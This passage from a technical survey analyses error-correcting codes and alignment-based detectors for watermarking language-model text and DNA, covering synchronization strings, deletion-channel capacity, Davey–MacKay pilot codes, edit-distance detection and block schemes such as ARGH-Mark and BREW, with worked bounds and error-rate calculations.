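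The bound adds information only when n is well above 1/ε, which is 10,000 symbols here. Even then, a small alphabet is hard to guarantee. By the survey's counting argument, a random string is ε-self-matching with high probability if its alphabet has more than about e²/ε² symbols. For ε = 0.0001 that is roughly 740 million symbols, so the argument guarantees a smaller alphabet than numbering the positions only when the codeword is longer than that.

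### Better results from a stronger string

The 2017 paper also defines a stricter kind of index, the ε-synchronization string, in which any two neighbouring stretches with total length l have an insertion-deletion distance greater than (1 − ε)·l. This condition applies at every place and every scale, whereas the self-matching property limits only the total number of bad lines. The stricter condition implies that every stretch of the string is ε-self-matching.

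With such a string, the number of misplaced symbols can depend on the number of edits instead of the length of the text. If the editor only deletes, the decoder can assign each received index symbol to the earliest position that fits. After k deletions, this misplaces at most k·ε/(1 − ε) of the surviving symbols, which is no more than five for k = 50 and ε = 0.1. For mixtures of insertions and deletions, Haeupler and Shahrasbi describe a slower decoder that leaves at most (1 + ε)(3i + d) half-errors after i insertions and d deletions. With 25 of each and ε = 0.1, the limit is again 110 half-errors, but the 1,000 positions no longer each need a separate label.

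Synchronization strings still need a larger alphabet as ε shrinks. Any 1/ε consecutive symbols must all differ, so ε = 0.1 requires at least ten symbols. The 2017 existence proof uses an alphabet whose size grows like 1/ε⁴, which suggests thousands of symbols for the same ε.

*Synchronization Strings over the Optimal Alphabet* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if ε can be anything below 1, the smallest alphabet that allows strings of every length has three symbols. The paper's best three-symbol strings need ε above 215/216, however, so two neighbouring stretches may differ by as little as half a percent of their joint length. At that ε, the bound of 3√ε·n stray symbols is almost three times the length of the codeword, so it guarantees nothing.

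### The Singleton bound

A code that survives any δn insertions and deletions must survive the deletion of the last δn symbols. The remaining (1 − δ)n symbols must still identify the message, so the rate is at most 1 − δ. This is the Singleton bound for insertions and deletions. A substitution is a deletion plus an insertion, so if an editor replaces 30% of the tokens, the code must tolerate δ = 0.6 and its rate is at most 0.4. If a paraphraser replaces half of them, δ reaches 1 and no positive rate is possible.

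For every δ below 1 and every γ > 0, Haeupler and Shahrasbi's codes reach a rate of 1 − δ − γ, which is within γ of the bound. Encoding takes linear time and decoding takes quadratic time. The construction attaches a self-matching index to a nearly optimal ordinary code, whose message symbols are made so large that the index takes up a negligible part of each pair. *Algebraic Geometry Codes Approach the Half-Singleton Bound with Constant Field Size* (2026) gives the limit for linear codes as (1 − δ)/2, and credits synchronization strings with the most insightful result for large fixed alphabets.

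Any code near the bound needs a large alphabet. An editor can delete every occurrence of the rarest symbols, which shortens the string by a share δ and shrinks the alphabet of what remains, so each surviving symbol carries less information. From this, the survey derives that a code with q symbols and a rate within γ of the limit must satisfy ln q ≥ (1 − δ)·ln(1/(1 − δ))/γ. To correct 10% of insertions and deletions at a rate within one percentage point of the limit, a code needs an alphabet of at least about 13,000 symbols.

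### How many deletions a binary code can survive

A binary code of length n that corrects n/2 deletions has at most two codewords, however large n is. Among any three binary strings of length n, two have the same majority bit. An editor can delete all but n/2 copies of that bit from both, and the receiver then can't tell them apart. By the same argument, a code over q symbols that corrects a fraction 1 − 1/q of deletions has at most q codewords.

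Random codewords fall far short of this limit. Two random binary strings share a subsequence of about four fifths of their length, so the largest fraction of deleted symbols a random code can correct is between 17% and 22%. Bukh, Guruswami and Håstad (2016), in *An improved bound on the fraction of correctable deletions*, did much better with codewords made of blocks that oscillate at different speeds. For example, the longest common subsequence of 01010101 and 00001111 has only five symbols, because matching a run of zeros in the slow string means skipping every 1 between the zeros of the fast one. Their simpler version corrects deletions of up to a third of the symbols, and a more elaborate one corrects any fraction below √2 − 1, or 41.4%. By contrast, no binary code of positive rate can correct worst-case flips in a quarter of its bits. A flip is harder to correct than a deletion, which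 is consistent with counting each flip as a deletion plus an insertion.

Guruswami, He and Li (2021) settled an open question in *The zero-rate threshold for adversarial bit-deletions is less than 1/2* by proving that binary codes cannot correct a fraction of deletions approaching one half. In any sufficiently large binary code, they find two codewords that oscillate in similar ways and therefore share more than half their symbols. The improvement they prove over one half is tiny, with an explicit figure of 10⁻⁴⁰. *Improved Constructions of Linear Codes for Insertions and Deletions* (2025) still cites this as the upper limit, so the true threshold lies between 41.4% and just under 50%.

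Watermarks that must look random tolerate fewer deletions. Dehmel and Li (2026), in *A Public-Key-Dependent Adversarial-Deletion Ceiling for Fixed-Alphabet Multi-Bit Pseudorandom Codes*, consider binary codes that carry a message and whose codewords nobody can distinguish from random bits without the secret key. If anyone can encode with a public key, an editor can defeat any such code by deleting more than about 20.7% of the symbols. This is because, as in random codes, codewords for two different messages have a common subsequence long enough that an editor can reduce both to it.

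Codes can correct many more deletions when the editor knows less. Guruswami and Li (2016), in *Coding against deletions in oblivious and online models*, proved that binary codes of positive rate exist for any fraction of deletions below 100%, provided the editor picks the positions without knowing the codeword. For each pattern of deletions, most codewords can still be decoded. An editor without the watermark key is close to this case, since they can see the words but not their classes. The match is imperfect if the split of the vocabulary never changes, because someone who deletes every "very" removes the same class each time.

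### What an index costs in prose

A watermark has to carry the index in the same tokens as the payload. The smallest workable index has three symbols and takes log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits per token, while ordinary prose offers only about one bit per word. The index alone therefore takes more bits than the model can supply without distorting its choices. With ten index symbols and a binary message, the vocabulary must be split into 20 classes, and each token would have to carry 4.3 bits.

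Golowich and Moitra suggest getting around this by treating several consecutive tokens as one large symbol, a "mega-token". If each token carries one bit, a symbol from an alphabet of 13,000 takes about 14 tokens. About half of these mega-tokens contain at least one edit if an editor changes each token independently with probability 5%. The receiver must also find where each mega-token begins, which is the original synchronization problem.

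Embedding errors similarly use up most of the edits that the binary codes can correct. In the test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, about 40 of every 200 tokens carried the wrong symbol. If a worst-case code has to correct these errors, they count as about 80 operations. Bukh and colleagues' limit of 41.4% allows 82 in a codeword of that length, so the editor could delete only about two tokens before correction was no longer guaranteed. Even this estimate is generous, because the limit holds for long codewords at a rate that may be extremely low.

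If a model could supply the entropy, an index would help with reordered clauses more than the theorem guarantees. When an editor swaps two clauses of twelve tokens each, the swap counts as 24 edits under the theorem, but the index symbols move with their tokens. The decoder's first round matches the surrounding text and one of the clauses, and a later round would probably put the other back in its original place. The index doesn't help in this way when an editor replaces words, because the index symbols disappear with the original words.

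Using the same index string for every output also undermines secrecy, because the tenth token, for example, is always biased towards the same class, and anyone who compares enough outputs can detect the pattern. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, point out that this violates the requirement that codewords look random. Drawing a fresh random index for each text would remove the pattern, and random strings make good indices. But the detector would then need to recover that index from the edited text alone, and sending it through the text would already require a random-looking code that survives edits. Golowich and Moitra avoid a separate index by letting the value of each symbol indicate a position, but this requires a large alphabet.

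## Aligning the received text with a known sequence: from Davey and MacKay to edit-distance detection

An editor without the key can't aim edits at the weakest part of a watermark, so random edits are often a more realistic model than worst-case ones. Modelling edits as random also allows a different kind of detector, in which the sender and receiver both know a long string that influenced every symbol. The receiver can calculate how probable each history of insertions and deletions is, and look for the alignment, or pairing of received symbols with positions in the known string, that best explains the received text.

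### The deletion channel and its capacity

The binary deletion channel, the simplest model of random edits, drops each bit independently with probability d and delivers the others in order. An erasure channel that loses bits at the same rate but marks each gap has capacity 1 − d. The deletion channel's capacity is at most 1 − d, because a receiver who sees the gaps can always ignore them.

Nobody has found a formula for the deletion channel's exact capacity, which Mitzenmacher calls "quite simply disturbing" in *A Survey of Results for Deletion Channels and Related Synchronization Channels*. In *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (September 2026), Papailiopoulos determined the capacity numerically to within 0.0095 bits for every deletion probability d, using language-model agents to develop the proofs and run the checks. In 2023, the best lower and upper bounds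 at d = 50% were still 0.104 and 0.202 bits.

| Deletion probability | Erasure channel, bits per sent bit | Deletion channel, bits per sent bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.566–0.573 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.239–0.251 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.114–0.131 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.051–0.067 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.012–0.023 |

Good codes for this channel differ from ordinary ones. The usual existence proof picks codewords at random, and Mitzenmacher shows when this fails for a decoder that looks for the only codeword containing the received string as a subsequence. Matching each received bit in an unrelated random codeword uses two of its bits on average, so once more than half the bits are deleted, almost every codeword contains the received string and the decoder can't identify the one that was sent. Codewords with longer runs of equal bits do better, because the runs of one codeword rarely line up with those of another.

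Another construction works for every value of d. The sender replaces each bit with a random number of copies, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λ/(1 − d). The number of surviving copies then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, whatever d is, so one code for this "Poisson-repeat" channel yields a code for every deletion channel. With λ = 1.79, the capacity is at least 0.1185·(1 − d), about a ninth of the erasure channel's capacity at every d. Rubinstein and Con (2023), in *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds on the Capacity*, raised the factor to 0.1221. Aghajan and Duman (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Deletion Channel Capacity in the High-Deletion Regime*, proved that the Poisson method becomes exact as d approaches 100% and λ approaches 0. They also report an AI-assisted upper bound of (1 − d)/4 for d of at least 65%, with a computer-checked proof in the language Lean.

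Capacity is not the main obstacle for a watermark. At 0.566 bits per token, a text of 200 tokens could carry 113 bits despite 10% random deletions. If embedding errors also make one symbol in five wrong at random, even a receiver who knew where the deletions were could get at most 0.9 × 0.28, or 0.25, bits per token, or 50 bits in 200 tokens. A 20-bit user number would still fit. But capacity is a limit for very long codewords, and Papailiopoulos's result does not provide an efficient encoder or decoder.

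### Davey and MacKay's code

Davey and MacKay (2000), in *Watermark codes*, proposed a practical scheme for correcting insertions, deletions and substitutions, and a 2001 journal article described it in full. Their "watermark" is a known, random-looking string that the receiver uses to find its place. It does not mark a text's origin, so "pilot string" is a less confusing name for it here.

An outer code first turns the message into a codeword of fairly large symbols. Davey and MacKay used a low-density parity-check code, whose decoder works with probabilities instead of definite symbols. The encoder then writes each symbol as a short string with few ones. The four values of a two-bit symbol could become 00000, 10000, 00100 and 00001. The encoder joins these strings into one sparse string, flips the pilot string's bits wherever the sparse string has a 1, and sends the result. Most sent bits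 therefore match the pilot string, and the flipped bits carry the message. Each sent bit serves for both synchronization and the message, whereas a synchronization string needs a separate index symbol next to each message symbol.

The receiver has the pilot string but not the sparse one. Its decoder tracks the drift, which is the number of insertions so far minus the number of deletions. A bit sent at position i arrives at position i plus the drift. In the following example, the sparse string flips bit 2 and the channel then deletes bit 7.

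| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot string | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Received, read with drift 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Received, read with drift −1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

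With drift 0, the received bits agree with the pilot string at five of the first six positions, but at only one of the next five. With drift −1, positions 8 to 12 all agree. Bit 7 was probably deleted, and the mismatched bit at position 2 probably carries data.

The decoder can calculate the probability of each possible history. If the channel only deletes, exactly one of the twelve bits is missing, so there are twelve histories. Suppose that one bit in ten of the sparse string is a 1. Each additional mismatch then makes a history nine times less probable. Losing bit 7 requires one mismatch, losing bit 5, 6 or 8 requires two, and every other history requires at least three. The correct history, the loss of bit 7, therefore has a probability of 72%. The probability that bit 2 carries a 1 is higher, at 98%, because nearly all the plausible histories have a 1 there, so the decoder can read the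 message without establishing exactly where the deletion happened.

Longer transmissions have far too many histories to list, so the decoder adds up their probabilities with a hidden Markov model. In this model, an unobserved state, here the drift, changes step by step with known probabilities and affects what the observer sees. *Reliable communication over non-binary insertion/deletion channels* (2012) describes a version for larger alphabets, in which each sent symbol produces between 0 and I + 1 received ones, where I is the largest number of insertions allowed at one place. It then applies the standard forward–backward algorithm. A forward pass computes, for each position and drift, the total probability of all histories that lead there. A backward pass does the same from the end. The product of the two shows how probable each drift is at each position, given everything received. The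 inner decoder uses these results to compute a probability for each value of each outer symbol, and the outer code corrects the remaining errors.

The table of states stays small. With 5% deletions and 5% insertions, the drift after 200 symbols is typically four or five places from zero, so a table of 200 positions by 41 drifts covers almost every case. The decoder also doesn't need to be given the block boundaries, because the pilot string runs through the whole transmission, whereas short Varshamov–Tenengolts blocks have no pilot string.

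In text, embedding errors make the received symbols agree less often with the pilot string. If one symbol in ten is flipped to carry data and one in five is embedded wrongly, a received symbol agrees with the correct pilot bit 74% of the time, compared with 90% in the example. At a deletion rate of 5%, the odds against a deletion at any given place are 19 to 1. To overcome these odds, the decoder needs three or four more symbols on average at 90% agreement, and about twelve at 74%. Embedding errors also make the data harder to recover, since a deliberate flip looks just like an embedding error. Even with perfect synchronization, sparse data of this density could carry only about 0.105 bits per token, or 21 bits in 200 tokens. A denser string would carry more, but it would further reduce agreement with the pilot.

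### A key sequence in place of a pilot string

A zero-bit watermark carries no data, so the known string can use every token. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues built a text watermark on this principle in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). The provider and detector share a key sequence of n random entries. For each text, the program picks a random starting place in the sequence and uses one entry per token as the randomness for drawing that token, returning to the beginning when it reaches the end.

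For a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, each entry in the key is a number ξ between 0 and 1. The program prints 0 if ξ is at most the model's probability for 0, and otherwise prints 1. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this scheme distortion-free because, over random keys, each token appears exactly as often as it would without a watermark. Anyone with the key can still see that small numbers tend to go with 0 and large ones with 1. For a full vocabulary, the program can use inverse transform sampling. It puts the tokens in a random order, adds up their probabilities in that order, and prints the first token at which the total reaches ξ.

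A different rule, exponential minimum sampling, worked better in their experiments. Each key entry holds a random number for each token in the vocabulary, and the program chooses the token for which −log(number)/probability is smallest. Over random keys, this selects each token with exactly its own probability. The chosen token's number tends to be high, averaging 0.91 if the token had a probability of 10% and 0.67 if it had a probability of 50%. For a forced token, which has a probability of 100%, the average is 0.5, the same as in unmarked text, so forced tokens provide no evidence of the watermark.

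The detector doesn't know the prompt, the model's probabilities or the starting place. It has to find the stretch of key that fits the text. To allow for insertions and deletions, it computes an alignment cost D between a string of tokens y and a string of key entries ξ, taking the smallest of three values:

- D(y without its first token, ξ without its first entry) + c(first token, first entry)
- D(y, ξ without its first entry) + γ
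- D(y without its first token, ξ) + γ

The first option pairs a token with a key entry and adds c to the edit distance, where c is small if the two fit. The second skips a key entry, as if someone had deleted its token. The third skips a token, as if someone had inserted it. Each skip adds γ.

Suppose the key entries are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, which closely match the text 0101, and c is the distance between a bit and a key entry. An editor deletes the second token, which leaves 001. If γ = 0.4, pairing the tokens and entries in order gives 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.8 for the three tokens plus 0.4 for the unused fourth entry, a total of 2.2. If the detector skips the entry 0.9 instead, the total is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9.

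In practice, the detector compares blocks of k tokens with blocks of k key entries and reports the lowest cost. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) criticizes the equal lengths because they can disturb the alignment after insertions or deletions. This happens in the example when only the first three key entries are available. The best alignment then has a cost of 1.0 and pairs the surviving 1 with 0.9, the number that belonged to the deleted token. The paper therefore defines a distance that allows text and key to differ in length. *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2024) uses the original cost, with γ = 0.4, to find the watermarked passages of a mixed text.

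A low edit distance is weak evidence of a watermark by itself, because the detector has searched many alignments for the lowest one. The detector repeats the search with T new random keys. If R of them fit the text at least as well as the real key, the p-value is (R + 1)/(T + 1). For text written without the key, the real key is just another random key, so a p-value of 1% or less occurs at most 1% of the time. This bound requires no assumptions about language. With T = 5,000, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002.

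For a text of m tokens, one search takes on the order of m·n·k² steps, or n·m² if the block is the whole text. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds on a laptop for a key of 10,000 entries. Repeating the search for thousands of random keys would take hours, but a detector can instead compare the text's alignment score with those of unmarked texts scored in advance.

A short key makes detection faster but makes the model more likely to produce the same text twice. Golowich and Moitra point out that once a key of length n is fixed, a given prompt can produce at most n different texts, one for each starting position in the key, and a repeat is likely after about √n requests. For n = 256, that is about 16 requests. Kuditipudi and colleagues nevertheless recommend a key of about this length, since they saw no loss of quality in the texts.

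### What the two robustness lemmas cover

Kuditipudi and colleagues proved two robustness lemmas for inverse transform sampling. Both depend on the text's watermark potential α, which is 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. If the model has only one possible token at every step, α = 0.

One lemma deals with substitutions. If the block is the whole text, k tokens long, and the vocabulary is large, the probability that a random key fits as well as the real one is at most about

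2n·exp(−k·α̃²/288).

Here α̃ is the watermark potential that remains after the edits. It counts only the tokens the editor left alone, minus a tiny amount for each one replaced. If an editor replaces half the tokens at random, α̃ falls by half, and the text must be roughly four times as long for the same bound. But the watermark remains detectable in a long enough text at any fixed substitution rate below 100%, provided that the remaining tokens were not forced.

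The constants in the bounds are poor. Text from LLaMA-7B, one of the models in the experiments, had an average watermark potential of 0.59. At that value, the bound falls to 1% only after about 12,000 tokens, even for unedited text. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer the bounds as intuition for when detection should work, not as estimates of how many tokens it needs.

The lemma for insertions and deletions is much weaker. Suppose an editor makes fewer than εm insertions and deletions, with each substitution counting as two. The bound then becomes

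m·n·(2k)^(k/(4γ−1))·exp(−k·(α − γε)²/288),

where α − γε counts as zero if it is negative. The factor with 2k reflects the many ways of placing gaps in a block. To keep it under control, γ has to grow in proportion to log k. But the product γε must also stay below α, so the permitted share of edits has to shrink like 1/log k. Since k must grow for the bound to approach zero, Golowich and Moitra conclude that the lemma covers a constant fraction of substitutions but only a "slightly sub-constant" fraction of edits once insertions and deletions can occur.

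With the actual constants, the lemma tolerates even less editing than "slightly" suggests. For blocks of 200 tokens and α = 0.59, γ must exceed about 1,240, which limits the editor to fewer than one edit per 2,000 tokens. Longer blocks permit even fewer. Kuditipudi and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is loose and that values of γ below 1 work much better in practice, but the lemma applies only when γ is above 1/2, and it guarantees nothing for values between 1/2 and 1.

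In experiments, Kuditipudi and colleagues used OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to generate continuations of news-like texts with a key of 256 entries, then randomly substituted, inserted or deleted tokens. With exponential minimum sampling and gaps allowed in the alignment, texts of 35 tokens still had a median p-value of at most 1% after 40–50% of the tokens were edited. Without gaps, the same watermark withstood substitutions about as well but was far more vulnerable to insertions and deletions, which is evidence that the gaps make it robust to those edits.

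### Single-base edits in watermarked DNA

Alignment relies on edits having only local effects. Changing one word in an English sentence alters a token or two and leaves later tokens unchanged. But in DNA written by a language model, a single inserted letter can change every later token. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) used this sensitivity to measure the effect of one lost or added symbol directly.

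The two models, Carbon-500M and GENERator-v2, write DNA in tokens of six bases, where a base is one of the four letters of the genetic alphabet. The finished sequence doesn't show where the tokens begin. After an insertion or deletion, a reader who keeps counting in sixes divides the rest of the sequence differently and recovers none of the original tokens after the edit, so there are none to align with a key sequence.

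Provatas and colleagues used SynthID, a text watermark from Google DeepMind that does not depend on absolute position. The key and the preceding four tokens give each candidate token 30 mark bits, and the sampling favours candidates whose bits are 1. A detector can recompute these bits from any intact stretch if it starts at the right base. It therefore tries every starting base, both strands of the DNA and four window lengths, from 384 to 3,072 bases. For a test sequence of 3,456 bases, of which the model wrote 3,072, this makes 16,136 windows. In each window, the detector counts the ones and calculates the probability of getting at least that many by chance. It multiplies the smallest of these probabilities by the number of windows, to correct for testing so many, and reports a watermark if the result is at most 1%.

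The test used two marked sequences for each of 1,544 prompts, or 3,088 per model. The detector found all of them, both unedited and after a single base was substituted, inserted or deleted, but the strength of the evidence changed greatly. Provatas and colleagues measure strength as the negative base-10 logarithm of a window's chance probability, and detection requires 6.21.

| Edit (Carbon-500M) | Median strength of the best window | Sequences in which the full 3,072-base window was strongest |
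|---|---|---|
| None | 792.9 | 3,087 of 3,088 |
| One substitution | 777.6 | 3,087 of 3,088 |
| One insertion | 441.8 | 1,724 of 3,088 |
| One deletion | 437.7 | 1,663 of 3,088 |

A substitution reduced the strength by about 2%, and an insertion or deletion reduced it by about 45%. An insertion or deletion at a random place splits the sequence into two parts, and the median length of the longer part is three quarters of the whole. When the full window is aligned with that part, it keeps three quarters of its surplus of ones. Strength grows roughly with the square of the surplus, so it falls to about 9/16, a loss of 44%. A half-length window entirely within the longer part has half the original strength. It should therefore be stronger than the full window whenever the longer part is less than 71% of the sequence, which happens for 41% of edit positions. In the Carbon sequences, a shorter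 window was strongest in 44% of cases after an insertion and 46% after a deletion.

Correcting for the search over 16,136 windows raises the threshold by only 4.2, compared with a starting strength of almost 800. Some multi-bit text watermarks also search over shifted windows, but with a much smaller margin of evidence.

Provatas and colleagues then increased the number of edits, with each insertion or deletion adding or removing one to five bases. At one edit per 50 bases, or 61 per sequence, the detector missed only one marked sequence across both models and all types of edit. At one per 20 bases, it still found nearly all the sequences with substitutions, but only about 93% of those with insertions or deletions. At one per ten, it found 19% of the sequences with substitutions and about 5% of the others. At that rate, the stretches between edits were often shorter than the smallest window,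 but a window doesn't have to be free of edits, because misaligned tokens only dilute the surplus. A program placed all these edits at random, without using the detector, so the figures don't apply to an editor who can test each change against it.

### Editors who cut and rearrange

Davey and MacKay's decoder and the alignment used by Kuditipudi and colleagues both move through the known string in one direction. If an editor swaps two clauses, an alignment can keep one in place but must treat the other as deleted and reinserted elsewhere. A detector that searches for short blocks can still find a moved passage if the passage is long enough to give a low p-value by itself.

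Cuts cause trouble even when the remaining tokens stay in order. An editor can delete a twelve-token clause in one decision, but a decoder that assumes independent deletions treats the cut as twelve unlikely events. At a deletion rate of 5%, the prior odds against them are about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1. If the symbols agree with the pilot string 74% of the time, it takes about 140 further tokens in the right order to overcome those odds. Until then, the decoder may treat the text after the cut as a long series of wrong symbols.

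The remedy is a decoder whose probabilities reflect how the edits occur. *Watermark-Based Code Construction for Finite-State Markov Channel with Synchronisation Errors* (2022) notes that the standard model has no memory, and adapts Davey and MacKay's code to a channel whose error rates change with a hidden state. *Invisible Flow Watermarks for Channels with Dependent Substitution, Deletion, and Bursty Insertion* (2013) tracks drift in streams of network packets, where losses depend on one another and extra packets arrive in bursts. A text detector could similarly penalize opening a gap heavily and extending it lightly. But setting those penalties would first require measuring how editors cut text, and a student shortening an essay may cut differently from a paraphrasing program.

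The gap cost γ reflects a similar assumption. In a probabilistic model, an edit that occurs with probability p adds −log p to the cost of a history, so setting γ high means assuming that edits are rare. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that lowering γ improved robustness up to a point, but also weakened detection with long keys, because more alignments then fit by chance. For exponential minimum sampling they chose γ = 0. Even then, skipping a token forgoes the reduction in total cost that a good pairing would bring.

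To test these choices on text rewritten by a program, they had a translation model turn watermarked English into French or Russian and back. Exponential minimum sampling with gaps could still detect the watermark in texts of 50 tokens. After translation through French, the version without gaps did about as well, because large pieces of the original wording had often survived intact. Independent edits at a rate of 40% would have left unchanged stretches of only a token or two, so the detector benefited from the clustering of the translation's changes. Translation through Russian did more damage, and of the watermarks tested, only the version with gaps could still reliably reach a p-value below 5%, however long the text was.

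Low entropy hurt detection more than translation through either language did. Kuditipudi and colleagues also watermarked answers to 200 typical requests from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model. The average watermark potential was only 0.28. Since the bounds depend on its square, detection needs more than four times as many tokens as it does for text from LLaMA-7B. The unedited answers had a median length of around 100 tokens, and the detector reached a p-value of 1% or less for only about a quarter of them. Translation lowered that share further. The green-list watermark did better on the same requests, before and after translation, but it did so by changing the model's choice of words.

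## Blocks, anchors and shifted windows: ARGH-Mark, BREW and CORE-BREW

Several multi-bit watermarks cut the text into blocks of fixed length and put a complete codeword in each, so heavy editing in one paragraph leaves the codewords elsewhere intact. The codes inside these blocks correct only substitutions. An insertion or deletion still moves every later block, so the detector has to find the blocks again before it can decode them. It can look for markers in the text or try several positions to see which one works.

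### Anchors

*ARGH-Mark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a short fixed pattern called an anchor. The paper's example starts with the message 1010. An extended Hamming code adds four parity bits, which are the sums modulo 2 of message bits 1, 2 and 3; 1, 2 and 4; 1, 3 and 4; and 2, 3 and 4. The codeword is therefore 10100101. The program writes the anchor 101, then the codeword twice, then the anchor again, so the pattern repeats every 19 tokens. At each step, it splits the vocabulary as in the green-list scheme and favours green tokens for a 1 and red tokens for a 0.

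It adds 5 to the logits of the favoured class for a message bit and 15 for an anchor bit. Adding 15 raises a class with 1% of the probability to more than 99.99%. If an anchor bit just after "Barack" favours a class that doesn't contain "Obama", the model will almost certainly not write "Obama".

To find the anchors, the detector slides a three-token window along the text and keeps each position where at least two of the three bits match. Random bits pass this test at half of all positions, so the detector also checks the spacing. Two anchors count as a valid pair only if about 16 tokens separate them, and the detector discards any text between invalid pairs. This can't exclude every false anchor, because the codeword 10100101 begins and ends with 101, and those copies recur every 19 tokens, as the real anchors do. Li and colleagues list a stricter separation of anchors from message bits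 as future work and concede that their anchors can be manipulated.

The detector lines up the segments between valid pairs and takes a majority vote on each of the eight codeword bits. If the result is 11100101, the first, second and fourth parity checks fail and the third holds. Only message bit 2 belongs to exactly the three failed checks, so the decoder flips it and recovers 10100101. If the vote gets two bits wrong, the decoder can detect the error but not correct it.

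A segment with an anchor at each end is 22 tokens long. If insertions and deletions affect 5% of positions at random, 0.95²², or 32%, of segments remain intact. A text of 200 tokens has about ten segments, so about three remain intact and supply six votes per bit. At a 10% rate, only one segment remains intact on average. A single-deletion code inside each block could repair some of the damaged segments that ARGH-Mark discards.

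Li and colleagues tested 384-token texts from OPT-1.3B with 16-bit messages. They recovered the whole message from 95% of the texts after deletions, 99.9% after additions and 91% after substitutions. They do not state how many tokens they changed, so these figures are hard to compare with other results. They also report no false-positive rate and no test with paraphrases. Removing the anchors lowered their robustness score by only 1.5 points, compared with 3.5 points for removing the Hamming code. Anchors are meant to handle insertions and deletions, so the edits may have been too light to test them properly.

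### One expected codeword per block

*Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents BREW, a scheme that uses no anchors. BREW uses BCH codes, a classical family that corrects substitutions. The default version turns a 6-bit payload into a 31-bit codeword and can correct any seven wrong bits. A 200-token text has room for six of these 31-bit blocks, and a 500-token text for sixteen. All blocks carry the same payload. Before encoding each block, the encoder adds a different six-bit mask, supplied by the key, to the payload. The key and the block number also determine how the vocabulary is split within each block.

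The detector first tries to decode every block, counts each decoded block as a vote for a payload, and picks the payload with the most votes. It then uses that payload and the key to compute the codeword each block should contain, called its designated codeword, and counts the blocks that decode to their designated codewords. By default, one match is enough to flag the text.

The designated codeword matters because a decoder that accepts any valid codeword will find one in much unmarked text. Each codeword has 3,572,224 strings within seven flips. The code has 64 codewords, so 64 × 3,572,224 of the 2³¹ possible strings, or 10.6%, decode to a codeword. The probability that at least one of six blocks does so by accident is 49%. A single designated codeword accounts for only 0.17% of strings. Kim and colleagues found that the Reed–Solomon decoder by Qu and colleagues, which does not check for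 a designated codeword, flagged more than 90% of unmarked texts.

To cope with insertions and deletions, BREW also reads the text at several offsets. With a search range of five, it shifts the entire text by every amount from −5 to +5 and keeps the offset at which the most blocks match. In unmarked text, each offset gives the decoder a nearly new string and hence another chance of a false match. Eleven offsets raise the probability per block from 0.17% to 1.8%. The calculated rates for whole texts agree well with what Kim and colleagues measured:

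| Rule for flagging a text | 200 tokens, calculated | 200 tokens, measured | 500 tokens, calculated | 500 tokens, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any codeword, one offset | 49% | 48–52% | 83% | 82–86% |
| Designated codeword, one offset | 1.0% | 1.1–1.3% | 2.6% | 1.9–8.7% |
| Designated codeword, 11 offsets | 10% | 7.5–12.5% | 25% | 19–32% |

The measured ranges cover different strengths of the tilt. The bottom row comes from unmarked texts after synonym replacement.

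With a threshold of one block, however, the second stage would reject nothing that passed the first. In unmarked text, any block that decodes counts as a vote for some payload, so the winning payload has at least one block behind it, and that block necessarily matches the designated codeword computed from the payload. The false-positive rate at one offset would therefore be 49% again. The measured 1% fits a detector that was given the payload in advance. Kim and colleagues include a factor of 64 in their bound for a detector without that knowledge, but they call it negligible, which is wrong when one match is enough for detection.

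A provider that wants to know which of 64 customers requested a text should therefore require at least two blocks to agree. In six unmarked blocks, the probability that two agree by chance is about 15 × 64 × 0.00166², or 0.27%, at one offset, and at most 2.9% across eleven. Kim and colleagues tried a threshold of two on 200-token texts after replacing words with synonyms that have more tokens. False positives fell from 11% to 0.5%, but detection fell from 82% to 55%.

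The paper's main result, 96.5% detection with 2% false positives after 10% synonym substitution, also depends on a strong tilt of δ = 6. At that setting, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, fell from 31.8 to 10.2. At δ = 3, detection was 76% with no false positives, and the BLEU score was 20.1.

### How far a shifted window reaches

Suppose an editor inserts a token after every ten original ones and deletes nothing. After 50 original tokens, the text has drifted by five places, which is the limit of BREW's search. The drift grows from zero to three over the first block of 31 tokens, and from three to six over the second. The third block starts with a drift of six, so no offset between −5 and +5 lines up any part of it. The search can line up at least part of the first two blocks but none of the later ones, and a 200-token text has six blocks while a 500-token text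 has sixteen.

A wider search produces more false positives. The sixth block starts with a drift of 15, and covering that distance in both directions requires checking 31 offsets. Checking six blocks at 31 offsets each gives an unmarked text a 27% chance of an accidental match, even if the detector has the payload in advance.

Decoding can still fail when a window reaches the block, because the drift also changes inside it. In this example, any one offset aligns only about ten consecutive tokens. The other 21 match the codeword half the time by chance, so about ten bits are wrong, and the code can correct only seven. If the block has a single insertion, the best offset aligns the longer part. The shorter part averages about eight tokens, so only about four bits are wrong, which is within the code's limit.

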